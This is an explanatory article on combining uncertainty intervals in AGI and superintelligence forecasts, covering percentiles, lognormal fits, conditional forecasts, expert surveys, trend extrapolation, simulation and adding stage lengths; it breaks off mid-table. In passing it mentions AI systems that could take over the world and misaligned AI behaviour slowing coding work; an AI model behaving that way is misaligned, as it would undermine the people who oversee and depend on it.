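# Combining uncertainty intervals in forecasts of AGI and superintelligence

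## What does a range of arrival dates say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do almost everything a human mind can. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows when or whether either will arrive, so forecasters mostly give a range of dates with probabilities rather than a single year. Many estimate when AI will reach one level of capability, then how long it will take to reach the next, and combine the two. Doing this properly takes some probability theory, as well as agreement on which event the dates refer to and what the probabilities mean.

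### Milestones and their definitions

A milestone is a defined level of AI capability whose arrival date someone forecasts, and a gap is the time between the arrival of one milestone and the next. AGI itself makes a poor milestone, because different people define it differently. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of advanced AI, has mostly abandoned the word for that reason and works with narrower terms. The main ones, from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), are these:

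| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | A stronger version: as productive as a company whose coders all match its best one, each working 30 times faster and in 30 copies |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI that can fully automate AI research, with a sense of which research to pursue that matches the top human researcher's |
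| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Forecasters call the period from the automation of AI research, or a milestone near it, to superintelligence the takeoff.

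Differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. This gap is odd, since an occupation consists of tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says respondents may have pictured humans staying on in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought very carefully about the questions.

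In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, on a question with nearly 2,000 responses and a four-part definition. 80,000 Hours points out that this definition is too strict because it includes robotics, but also too lax because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, told Wiblin (2026) that his median for "transformative AI" was 2038. He defines this as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. The five-year gap between the two medians doesn't show that Ord is more cautious than Metaculus, because the forecasts are for different events. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, lists other events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the first impact in the physical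 world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### The curve and its percentiles

A full forecast for one milestone is a cumulative probability curve, which gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each date. The curve never falls, and it levels off at the probability that the milestone ever arrives. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050, which puts his curve at 94% in that year. The date when the curve reaches a given probability is called a percentile. The 50th percentile is the median, and the range from the 10th percentile to the 90th is the 80% interval.

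In the 2023 survey, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years described a very different curve from those who gave years for fixed probabilities. In principle, the two methods should produce the same curve.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, published a forecast for the arrival of the automated coder, with a 10th percentile of 2027.5, a 50th of 2032.5 and a 90th of 2085. This gives a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2027, 40% between then and mid-2032, 40% between mid-2032 and 2085, and 10% later or never. The 80% interval is 57.5 years long and still leaves a 20% chance of an outcome outside it. These figures were his overall judgement and were somewhat later than the output of the group's model. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported his revised percentiles as June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070.

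Lifland's interval expresses his degree of belief, though it is easy to confuse with a statistical confidence interval. A statistician computes a 95% confidence interval from a sample, using a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples. No such sample exists for the arrival of AGI, which will happen once or not at all. Data inform Lifland's interval, but only some inputs to the AI Futures Project's model have an empirical basis, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

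Asking ten times as many experts the same question would shrink the confidence interval around the panel's median answer to about a third of its width, but each expert's own range of dates would stay as wide as before. The proper test of a subjective interval like this is calibration, which means that about 80% of a forecaster's many 80% intervals should contain the outcome. AI milestones are few and tend to come early or late together, so no forecaster has much of a record to check.

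### The most likely year, the median and the mean

Lifland's December range is very right-skewed. His median is 5 years after his 10th percentile, but his 90th percentile is 52.5 years after his median. This shape is normal for arrival times, because a future milestone cannot arrive in the past but can arrive almost any number of years from now. He gave each year between mid-2027 and mid-2032 an average probability of 8%, and each year from then to 2085 an average of less than 1%.

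In a symmetrical bell curve, the most likely year (the mode), the median and the mean are the same. In a right-skewed distribution, the mode usually comes first, then the median, then the mean. The mode is the year in which the cumulative curve climbs fastest, and for Lifland it probably came before 2032. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probabilities, so a long tail makes it later. Three percentiles do not determine the mean, but they do limit how early it can be. Lifland's mean would be about 2035 if all the probability in each band fell at the band's earliest date. Spreading the probability evenly within each band, while placing the last tenth no later than 2085, gives a mean of about 2047.

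The difference between the median and the most likely year caused confusion over *AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Kokotajlo's median for the start of an intelligence explosion was 2027 when the work began and 2028 by publication. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the story's original date because 2027 was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he said that the team had tried to depict what they thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

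When the AI Futures Project published new forecasts at the end of 2025, some journalists measured the change from its old most likely year to its new medians. The group corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, later recorded that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had been late 2029 at that point. That looks like a slip of nearly three years from the title year, 2027, but it is at most two years from his old median of 2028. Even the second comparison is inexact, because the old median was for the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone. Several newspapers also mistook the default forecast on the group's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's.

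Someone who says AGI is "two years" away may mean that two years is the expected value (the mean), the median or some other percentile of their forecast. Koby Lewis discusses this ambiguity in a LessWrong post, "What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?" According to PulseAugur's summary, *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean*, Lewis argues that the median or another percentile is more practical, especially since AGI might never arrive, which would leave the expected value undefined.

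To compute a mean, one multiplies every possible date by its probability and adds up the results, but "never" has no date to multiply. If one treats it as infinitely far away, even a 0.1% chance of it makes the mean infinite. The median is still a date as long as the chance of "never" is below 50%, and the 90th percentile is a date only if that chance is below 10%. Lifland's 90th percentile of 2085 therefore implies that he thought the automated coder at least 90% likely to arrive eventually. A forecaster can still give a mean for the cases in which the milestone arrives, but has to say that the mean covers only those cases.

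### The lognormal distribution

Often a forecaster has two percentiles and needs a whole curve. For waiting times and other positive, right-skewed quantities, a common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It is symmetrical in ratios: taking at least twice as long as the median is exactly as likely as taking at most half as long. For an 80% interval from L to U years, the recipe is:

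- median = √(L × U)
- σ = ln(U/L) / 2.563
- mean = median × exp(σ²/2)
- most likely value = median × exp(−σ²)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the logarithm, a measure of spread, and 2.563 is the number of standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of any bell curve.

Suppose someone is 80% sure that a gap will last between 2 and 18 years, and we model its length as lognormal. The median is √(2 × 18), or 6 years. Sigma is ln 9 divided by 2.563, or 0.857, which makes the mean 6 × 1.444, or 8.7 years. The most likely length is 2.9 years. A single estimate of this person's belief could therefore be about three years, six years or almost nine, depending on whether it is the most likely length, the median or the mean.

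The wider the range, the further a lognormal's mean and most likely value are from its median. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that the gap before superintelligence will be less than 2 years, a 50% chance of less than 10 and a 75% chance of less than 50. Each length is five times the one before, which fits a lognormal. Since these are 25th and 75th percentiles, the divisor is 1.349 instead of 2.563, and sigma is about 2.4. The mean is then about 170 years, even though the forecast gives a 75% chance of less than 50, and the most likely length is under two weeks. Neither number would be much use to someone making plans, but the percentiles are still easy to understand.

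The recipe uses years counted from the date of the forecast, not calendar years. It ignores everything between the two ends of the range, so its result is worth checking against the forecaster's stated median, if there is one. In December 2025, Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years ahead. From the ends alone, the recipe gives a median of 9.4 years, or 2035, about three years later than the one he stated. His median was 4.3 times his 10th percentile, and his 90th percentile was 9 times his median. In a lognormal those two ratios would be equal, so his late tail was longer than that of a lognormal with the same 10th percentile and median.

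A lognormal also gives no probability to a milestone never arriving, because its cumulative probability approaches 100% over time. Someone who thinks the milestone may never arrive has to forecast separately whether it will arrive and, if so, when.

### Forecasts with a condition

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists for the probability of AGI before 2100, and then for the year it would arrive if it came before 2100 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' dates were a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated condition is met. Their median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on forecasting questions, also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

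Multiplying a conditional probability by the probability of its condition gives an ordinary probability. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%). The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The ordinary median, the year by which the probability reaches 50%, falls between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between those two points puts it at about 2057. So 2050 is several years too early to be the year by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not. The remaining 20% covers both "never" and "after 2100", which the survey figures do not separate.

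The 40% is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are both medians across people, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. In a panel of three, for example, one person might give a 90% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 20% chance that it comes by 2050. The second might give 80% and 90%, and the third 30% and 50%. The medians are again 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panelists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 18%, 72% and 15%, with a median of 18%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if ranking the panelists by how likely they thought AGI was gave the same order as ranking them by how soon they expected it. That seems plausible as a tendency, but the published medians are not enough to confirm it.

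A range of arrival dates also depends on how the forecast defines the event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same survey instead describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher bar for skill and does not mention cost.

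Other forecasts depend on what people decide to do. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 figures are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. (This last range covers probabilities for a fixed date, not dates.) An unconditional figure would also require the chance of a slowdown and a forecast for that case. If, say, TED-AI had a 50% chance before 2028 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown had a 30% chance, the overall chance would be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

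A conditional forecast does not measure cause and effect, so the difference between the 50% and the 10% does not show the effect of slowing down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of an election, where the chance of a bad economy if one party wins is not the same as the effect of that party's victory on the economy. Governments and companies may be more likely to slow AI development when progress is alarmingly fast. The cases with a slowdown would then include many in which AI was already close to the milestone, and the two conditional forecasts would differ by less than the delay that the slowdown caused.

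## How is a range for a single milestone made?

Forecasters make a range for a single milestone by surveying experts, extending a trend, or running a simulation with guessed inputs. Each method captures only some of the uncertainty, so two ranges of the same width can leave out different sources of it.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. The surveys' main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have stayed almost the same across waves, so the answers can be compared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 wave, which had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI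 venues.

Each respondent gives three points on a cumulative probability curve. Some name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Others get three fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and give a probability for each. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two adjustable numbers, as closely as possible to each person's three answers. They then average all the curves, date by date, and read off the year in which the average reaches 50%.

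The fitted curve includes many probabilities that respondents never gave. Suppose someone gives 10% within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 34% within 40. A constant chance of about 1% a year, which is one of the gamma curves, fits these answers almost perfectly. The cumulative probability then reaches 50% after 66 years and 90% after 219. This person's median is 26 years past the last date in the question, and it depends on the yearly chance staying the same. Like the lognormal, the gamma distribution gives no probability to HLMI never arriving, even if the respondent thinks that is possible.

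Questions about fixed dates have tended to produce later forecasts than questions about fixed probabilities. One likely reason is that the wording influences the answer. Someone asked for the year when the probability reaches 90% has to name a date, while someone asked about the next 10 years can give a low probability and leave the rest to the fitted curve. The survey pools the two groups, so its headline year depends on how many people got each version of the question. The AI Futures Project takes the size of this effect as a sign that most experts have not thought much about when AGI will arrive.

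AI Impacts published the newest wave of its survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Their 50% year was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations, which was a separate question. The 50% year for HLMI had been 2061 in the 2016 wave, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues.

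An averaged curve of this kind includes both each respondent's doubt and the disagreement between respondents, which can be very large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%.

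Disagreement matters most at the early end of the range. In the journal version of the 2023 survey paper, Korzekwa and his co-authors put the 10% date for HLMI at 2027, little more than three years after the survey. That 10% is an average, and it would be the same if one respondent in five gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 and everyone else gave it none. A typical respondent may therefore not have thought that HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

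Averaging does not remove an error that all respondents share. They read the same news and know the same systems, and between the 2022 and 2023 waves their 50% year moved by 12 years. The answers also rarely show how people arrived at their dates, though the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey allows a partial check because it included questions about the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, developed this measure. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

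When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered each question without thinking much about the other.

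### Extending a trend

That check was a small trend extrapolation. When a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the calculation needs only its current level, the level at which the milestone arrives and the doubling time.

- number of doublings = log₂(level needed / level now)
- waiting time = number of doublings × doubling time

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used this method for the automated coder. They extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at a leading AI company. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, these take about 21 months, so the automated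 coder would arrive in roughly May 2028.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Inputs | Doublings | Months to the automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 |
| Uplift of 32 needed instead of 20 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 4.2 | 15 |
| Uplift of 4 now instead of 2 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Uplift of 1.04 now instead of 2 | 8.9 | 44 |

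The 32 comes from the median case of the group's full model. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, because the waiting time depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Today's uplift matters far more, and estimates of it vary a lot. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downward, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound and chose 2 after weighing several such sources.

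Kokotajlo's doubling time is also a compromise. In the Anthropic surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong recent model lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would distort the estimated level of uplift more than its growth rate.

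The simple calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. In the full model, growth in uplift is close to exponential at first and then accelerates as the automated coder milestone gets closer. The model also allows for changes in the supply of computing power and human labour, and for AI speeding up AI research.

### How the measure sets the width

The group's earlier forecasts extrapolated the time horizon instead. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of the best model that METR had measured. Lifland estimated that AI would count as a superhuman coder at a horizon of ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. That estimate was for an extrapolation of METR's own test tasks, using METR's way of timing humans. For real work, timed against the best and most motivated humans, he thought a horizon of six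 months would be enough.

At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to one month takes 9.4 doublings, and going from 15 minutes to 1,200 years takes 23.2. At Lifland's median doubling time of 4.5 months, the low threshold would take three and a half years to reach and the high one almost nine. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore produces more than five years of spread, even if everything else is certain. Jurkovic's interval for the same threshold ran from 16 hours to 4,000 hours, or 6 to 14 doublings. Lifland's upper end is 600 times Jurkovic's, although both used the same METR data.

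They were also unsure whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. These are the waiting times from March 2025, without any further speed-up from AI:

| Doubling time | One-month threshold | Ten-year threshold | 1,200-year threshold |
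|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4.5 months | 3.5 years | 6.1 years | 8.7 years |
| 10% shorter each time | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 10% longer each time | 5.4 years | 14 years | 30 years |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the threshold hardly matters, because even an infinite number of doublings would fit into 45 months. If each takes longer, raising the threshold from one month to 1,200 years adds 25 years. It was unclear from the data which row was right, because METR's recent trend was faster than its long-run trend but rested on few data points.

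With a constant doubling time, the spread caused by an uncertain threshold is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(highest threshold / lowest threshold). For Lifland's horizon thresholds, this is 13.8 doublings, or 62 months. If the coding uplift threshold could be anywhere between 10 and 100, uplift minus 1 would have to reach between 9 and 99, a spread of 3.5 doublings, or 17 months at Kokotajlo's rate. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave this difference as a main reason for preferring uplift. They were also unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

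Uplift is hard to measure well. METR can test a model's time horizon on a fixed set of tasks, while estimates of current uplift depend heavily on small studies and employees' reports. More of the uncertainty in an uplift forecast is therefore about the start of the trend, whereas with the time horizon most of it is about the end.

Revenue is easier to measure than either, but it is less closely connected to any milestone. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, which the group compares with world GDP, around the end of 2031. A threshold of $10 trillion would bring the date forward by only 1.6 years, so the choice of threshold matters little if growth continues at that rate. But the group pointed out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually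 levelled off, and that revenue trends often change.

### Simulation over guessed inputs

An extrapolation with fixed inputs gives one date. To get a range, a forecaster has to let all the inputs vary together. Pairing every low value with every other low value, and every high value with every other high value, would make the range too wide, because such coincidences are rare. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation:

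1. Choose a range and a distribution for each input.
2. Draw one value at random for each input.
3. Follow the model through to a result with those values. This is one simulation run.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Sort the results and read off the percentiles.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) applies these steps to the pace of progress after AI fully automates AI research. It defines full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Its simulation estimates the speed of progress instead of an arrival date, but it shows how guessed inputs become a range.

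In each run, AI software repeatedly doubles in quality while computing power stays fixed. Three inputs largely determine the result. The initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves once AI takes over the research, ranges from a factor of 2 to 32. The returns to research, *r*, range from 0.4 to 3.6 and determine whether later doublings get faster or slower. The last input, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, ranges from 6 to 16 factors of ten.

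Assuming software had recently been doubling every three months, a speed-up of 8 makes the first doubling take about 11 days. After each doubling, the model multiplies the doubling time by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)), where *p* reflects the waste when many researchers work in parallel. With *p* at 0.3, which follows from the median assumptions, the next doubling takes 3% less time if *r* is 1.2, 14% less if *r* is 3.6, and 37% more if *r* is 0.4. The model then lowers *r* a little and repeats the calculation, until *r* reaches zero at the limit and progress stops.

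The ranges rest on evidence and a good deal of judgement. For *r*, Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate of 1.4 from research on computer vision. They raised it to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, and then to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would not grow, to 1.7 because the hardware would stay the same size, and to 1.2 because ideas would become harder to find. They set the range from a third of this final value to three times it. For the initial speed-up, most of their methods gave between 10 and 28, but they chose a median of 8 to be conservative.

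Each input has a log-uniform distribution, in which equal ratios have equal probability. For the initial speed-up, which ranges from 2 to 32, a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32, and the median is 8. A uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal distances, would have a median of 17. The choice matters even more for *r*, because progress accelerates only when *r* is above 1. With the same evidence and the same range of 0.4 to 3.6, the chance of that is 58% under a log-uniform distribution and 81% under a uniform one.

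A log-uniform distribution also gives zero probability to values outside its range, so the simulation has no chance of a speed-up above 32. If 2 and 32 were instead the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal, the median would still be 8, but there would be a 10% chance of a speed-up above 32.

The simulation gave about a 60% chance that software improvements would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The authors also concluded that thirty years of progress could not happen in one year without a major change in how AI works. But each factor of ten in their model is worth about a year of recent progress, and no run could have more than 16 of them. The simulation could never have produced thirty years, so this conclusion was built into its assumptions. The authors call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't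 put much faith in the specific numbers".

### What a model's range leaves out

A simulation's range includes uncertainty about the inputs but assumes that the equations are right. One range in the forecast behind *AI 2027* included even less uncertainty. Lifland and Jurkovic needed a date when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with numerical scores. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores over time and drew an 80% band around it. The band reflected only uncertainty about the highest achievable score, and they wrote that it was "not meant to represent an epistemic state".

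The curve reached their saturation score in 2026. They put the standard deviation of the highest possible score at 0.25 and noted that a change of this size moves the saturation date by about half a year, so an 80% band for the date would be roughly 15 months wide. Lifland's own 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, more than four times as long. Jurkovic's ended in November 2026 and was no wider than the band, so the width of a fitted band says little about how wide a forecaster's belief should be. (They used this date as the start of a chain of further gaps.)

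A model can also contain plain mistakes. In December 2025, a note was added to Lifland and Jurkovic's page about an error in the code that calculated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. In one example, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The error changed the model's median by about nine months. Running the model more times would not have widened the range to cover the error, because every run contained it.

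For reasons like these, the AI Futures Project's forecasters publish an "all-things-considered" forecast alongside the model's output. In April 2025, the time-horizon model gave Lifland a median of 2027 for the superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. The group's other model gave him a median of 2028, with an upper end after 2050. His all-things-considered median was 2030, later than either model's, with an upper end also after 2050. By May he had revised the time-horizon model in response to criticism, and it now gave a median of 2029 and an interval from 2026 to 2052, with the upper end 13 years later than in April.

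In December 2025, Lifland adjusted the new model's results for the automated coder. He moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, which extended the late tail much more than it shifted the middle. The AI Futures Project lists his main reasons as unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, which the model did not represent separately. He was also influenced by the earlier model, whose median was December 2028. He had intuitively guessed 2030, and he now thought that guess looked closer to the truth. He made a smaller correction for unknown mistakes this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

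Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, made his first such forecast in August 2026. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He said the model omitted some factors that could make the date earlier, such as higher spending on computing power than it assumed, and others that could make it later, such as poor judgement or misaligned behaviour in AI systems holding coding back.

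A cut like this could reflect a chance that the model is badly wrong. Suppose Halstead trusted the model with 75% probability and otherwise gave the automated coder a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035. His overall figures would then be 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% by 2030, and 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% by 2035. He did not say that he reasoned this way, and other combinations give the same totals. Whatever his reasoning, the cut nearly doubles the chance of arrival after January 2035, or never, from a little over 10% to 20%.

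Kokotajlo went the other way in the same update. He set his forecast one month earlier than the model's, because he judged that real progress was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which pointed to an automated coder in mid-2027. He also expressed slightly more confidence, since the calculations from uplift, time horizon and revenue gave him almost the same date. Agreement between three methods is weaker evidence when one person has guessed the inputs to all of them. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

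Lifland and Halstead had both stretched their forecasts for the automated coder towards later dates, but the next surprise was evidence of faster progress. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in their model, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. METR estimated that the total acceleration, from AI and everything else, was about twofold, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

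## What happens when uncertain stages are added together?

A forecast with several milestones needs a date for the first one and a length for each stage after it. The date of the last milestone is the first date plus the lengths of all the stages. When these numbers are uncertain, adding their medians usually doesn't give the median date of the last milestone. The simplest case is when the stages are independent, meaning that the length of one doesn't help predict the length of another.

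### Two stages of 1, 3 or 12 years

Suppose AI has to pass through two independent stages, and each takes 1, 3 or 12 years with equal probability. The median length of each stage is 3 years, so it is tempting to expect a total of 6. There are nine possible combinations, each with a probability of one in nine, and these are their totals in years:

| | Second stage takes 1 | Second stage takes 3 | Second stage takes 12 |
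|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage takes 1** | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| **First stage takes 3** | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| **First stage takes 12** | 13 | 15 | 24 |

The totals, in order, are 2, 4, 4, 6, 13, 13, 15, 15 and 24 years. The median is 13 years, more than twice the sum of the two stages' medians. The total is 6 years or less only if both stages avoid the 12-year outcome. Each stage has a 2/3 chance of avoiding it, so the chance that both do is 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%.

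Means are easier to work with, because they always add, whatever the shape of the distributions and whether or not the stages are independent. Each stage here has a mean of 5.3 years, so the mean total is 10.7. (This is below the median total of 13, so the usual order of median and mean in a right-skewed distribution has exceptions.)

Mathematicians call the operation behind these totals convolution. For each possible total, one finds every pair of lengths that produces it, multiplies the two probabilities in each pair, and adds up the products:

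| Total in years | Pairs that produce it | Probability | Probability of this total or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1+1 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 1+3, 3+1 | 22% | 33% |
| 6 | 3+3 | 11% | 44% |
| 13 | 1+12, 12+1 | 22% | 67% |
| 15 | 3+12, 12+3 | 22% | 89% |
| 24 | 12+12 | 11% | 100% |

The last column is the cumulative probability curve for the end of the second stage. The procedure is the same for smooth distributions, except that short slices of time replace the three fixed lengths. A Monte Carlo simulation that adds up the stages in each run gives the same answer.

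The example also shows that subtracting the medians in published forecasts can give the wrong median for the time between milestones. The second stage has a median of 3 years, but someone who saw only the medians for the two milestones, 3 and 13 years from now, might subtract them and conclude that it is 10. Subtracting the means would give the right mean for the second stage, but forecasters rarely publish means.

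### Adding the ends of intervals

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, also adds when stages are independent, but its square root, the standard deviation, does not. Each stage in the example has a standard deviation of 4.8 years, and the total has a standard deviation of 6.8 years rather than 9.6 because a long first stage is often offset by a short second one.

The half-width of an 80% interval on a bell curve is always 1.28 standard deviations, so the half-widths of independent stages combine as standard deviations do. The total's half-width is the square root of the sum of their squares. If one stage is uncertain by 5 years either way and another by 3, the total is uncertain by √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8 years, not 8. Most of this uncertainty comes from the wider stage. Learning the narrower stage's exact length would reduce the total's half-width to 5 years, but so would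 reducing the wider stage's half-width from 5 years to 4.

Adding the ends of the stages' intervals makes the range for the total too wide. If the durations of two stages follow independent bell curves of equal width, adding the lower ends and the upper ends of their 80% intervals gives a 93% interval for the total. With four such stages, it gives a 99% interval. The chance that all four finish before the sum of their 10th percentiles is about 0.5%, so calling that date the 10th percentile would overstate the chance of such an early arrival twentyfold.

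If stage lengths follow independent bell curves, their medians add up to the median of the total, because the median of a bell curve is also its mean. But stage lengths are mostly right-skewed, so adding their medians can give a large error, which does not go away as the number of stages grows. Suppose there are six independent stages, each equally likely to last 1, 3 or 12 years. The total is nearly symmetrical, as sums of many independent quantities tend to be. Its median and mean are both 32 years, while the six medians add up to 18 years.

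### The gaps in the AI 2027 forecast

The April 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027*, by Lifland and Jurkovic with the forecasting company FutureSearch, included a long sum of this kind, called the "benchmarks and gaps" model. The model started from the date when AI would saturate RE-Bench, which they defined as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. They then estimated how much more progress it would take to reach a superhuman coder.

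They divided this distance into seven gaps. Each gap ended at a milestone that included everything before it plus one new requirement, so the milestones were strictly harder each time and AI had to reach them in order. These are Lifland and Jurkovic's estimates and FutureSearch's, with medians first and 80% intervals in brackets. The unit is a month of AI progress at the pace of 2024:

| What the AI must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
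|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified coding projects that take humans about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Files totalling over 500,000 lines of code, instead of 20,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
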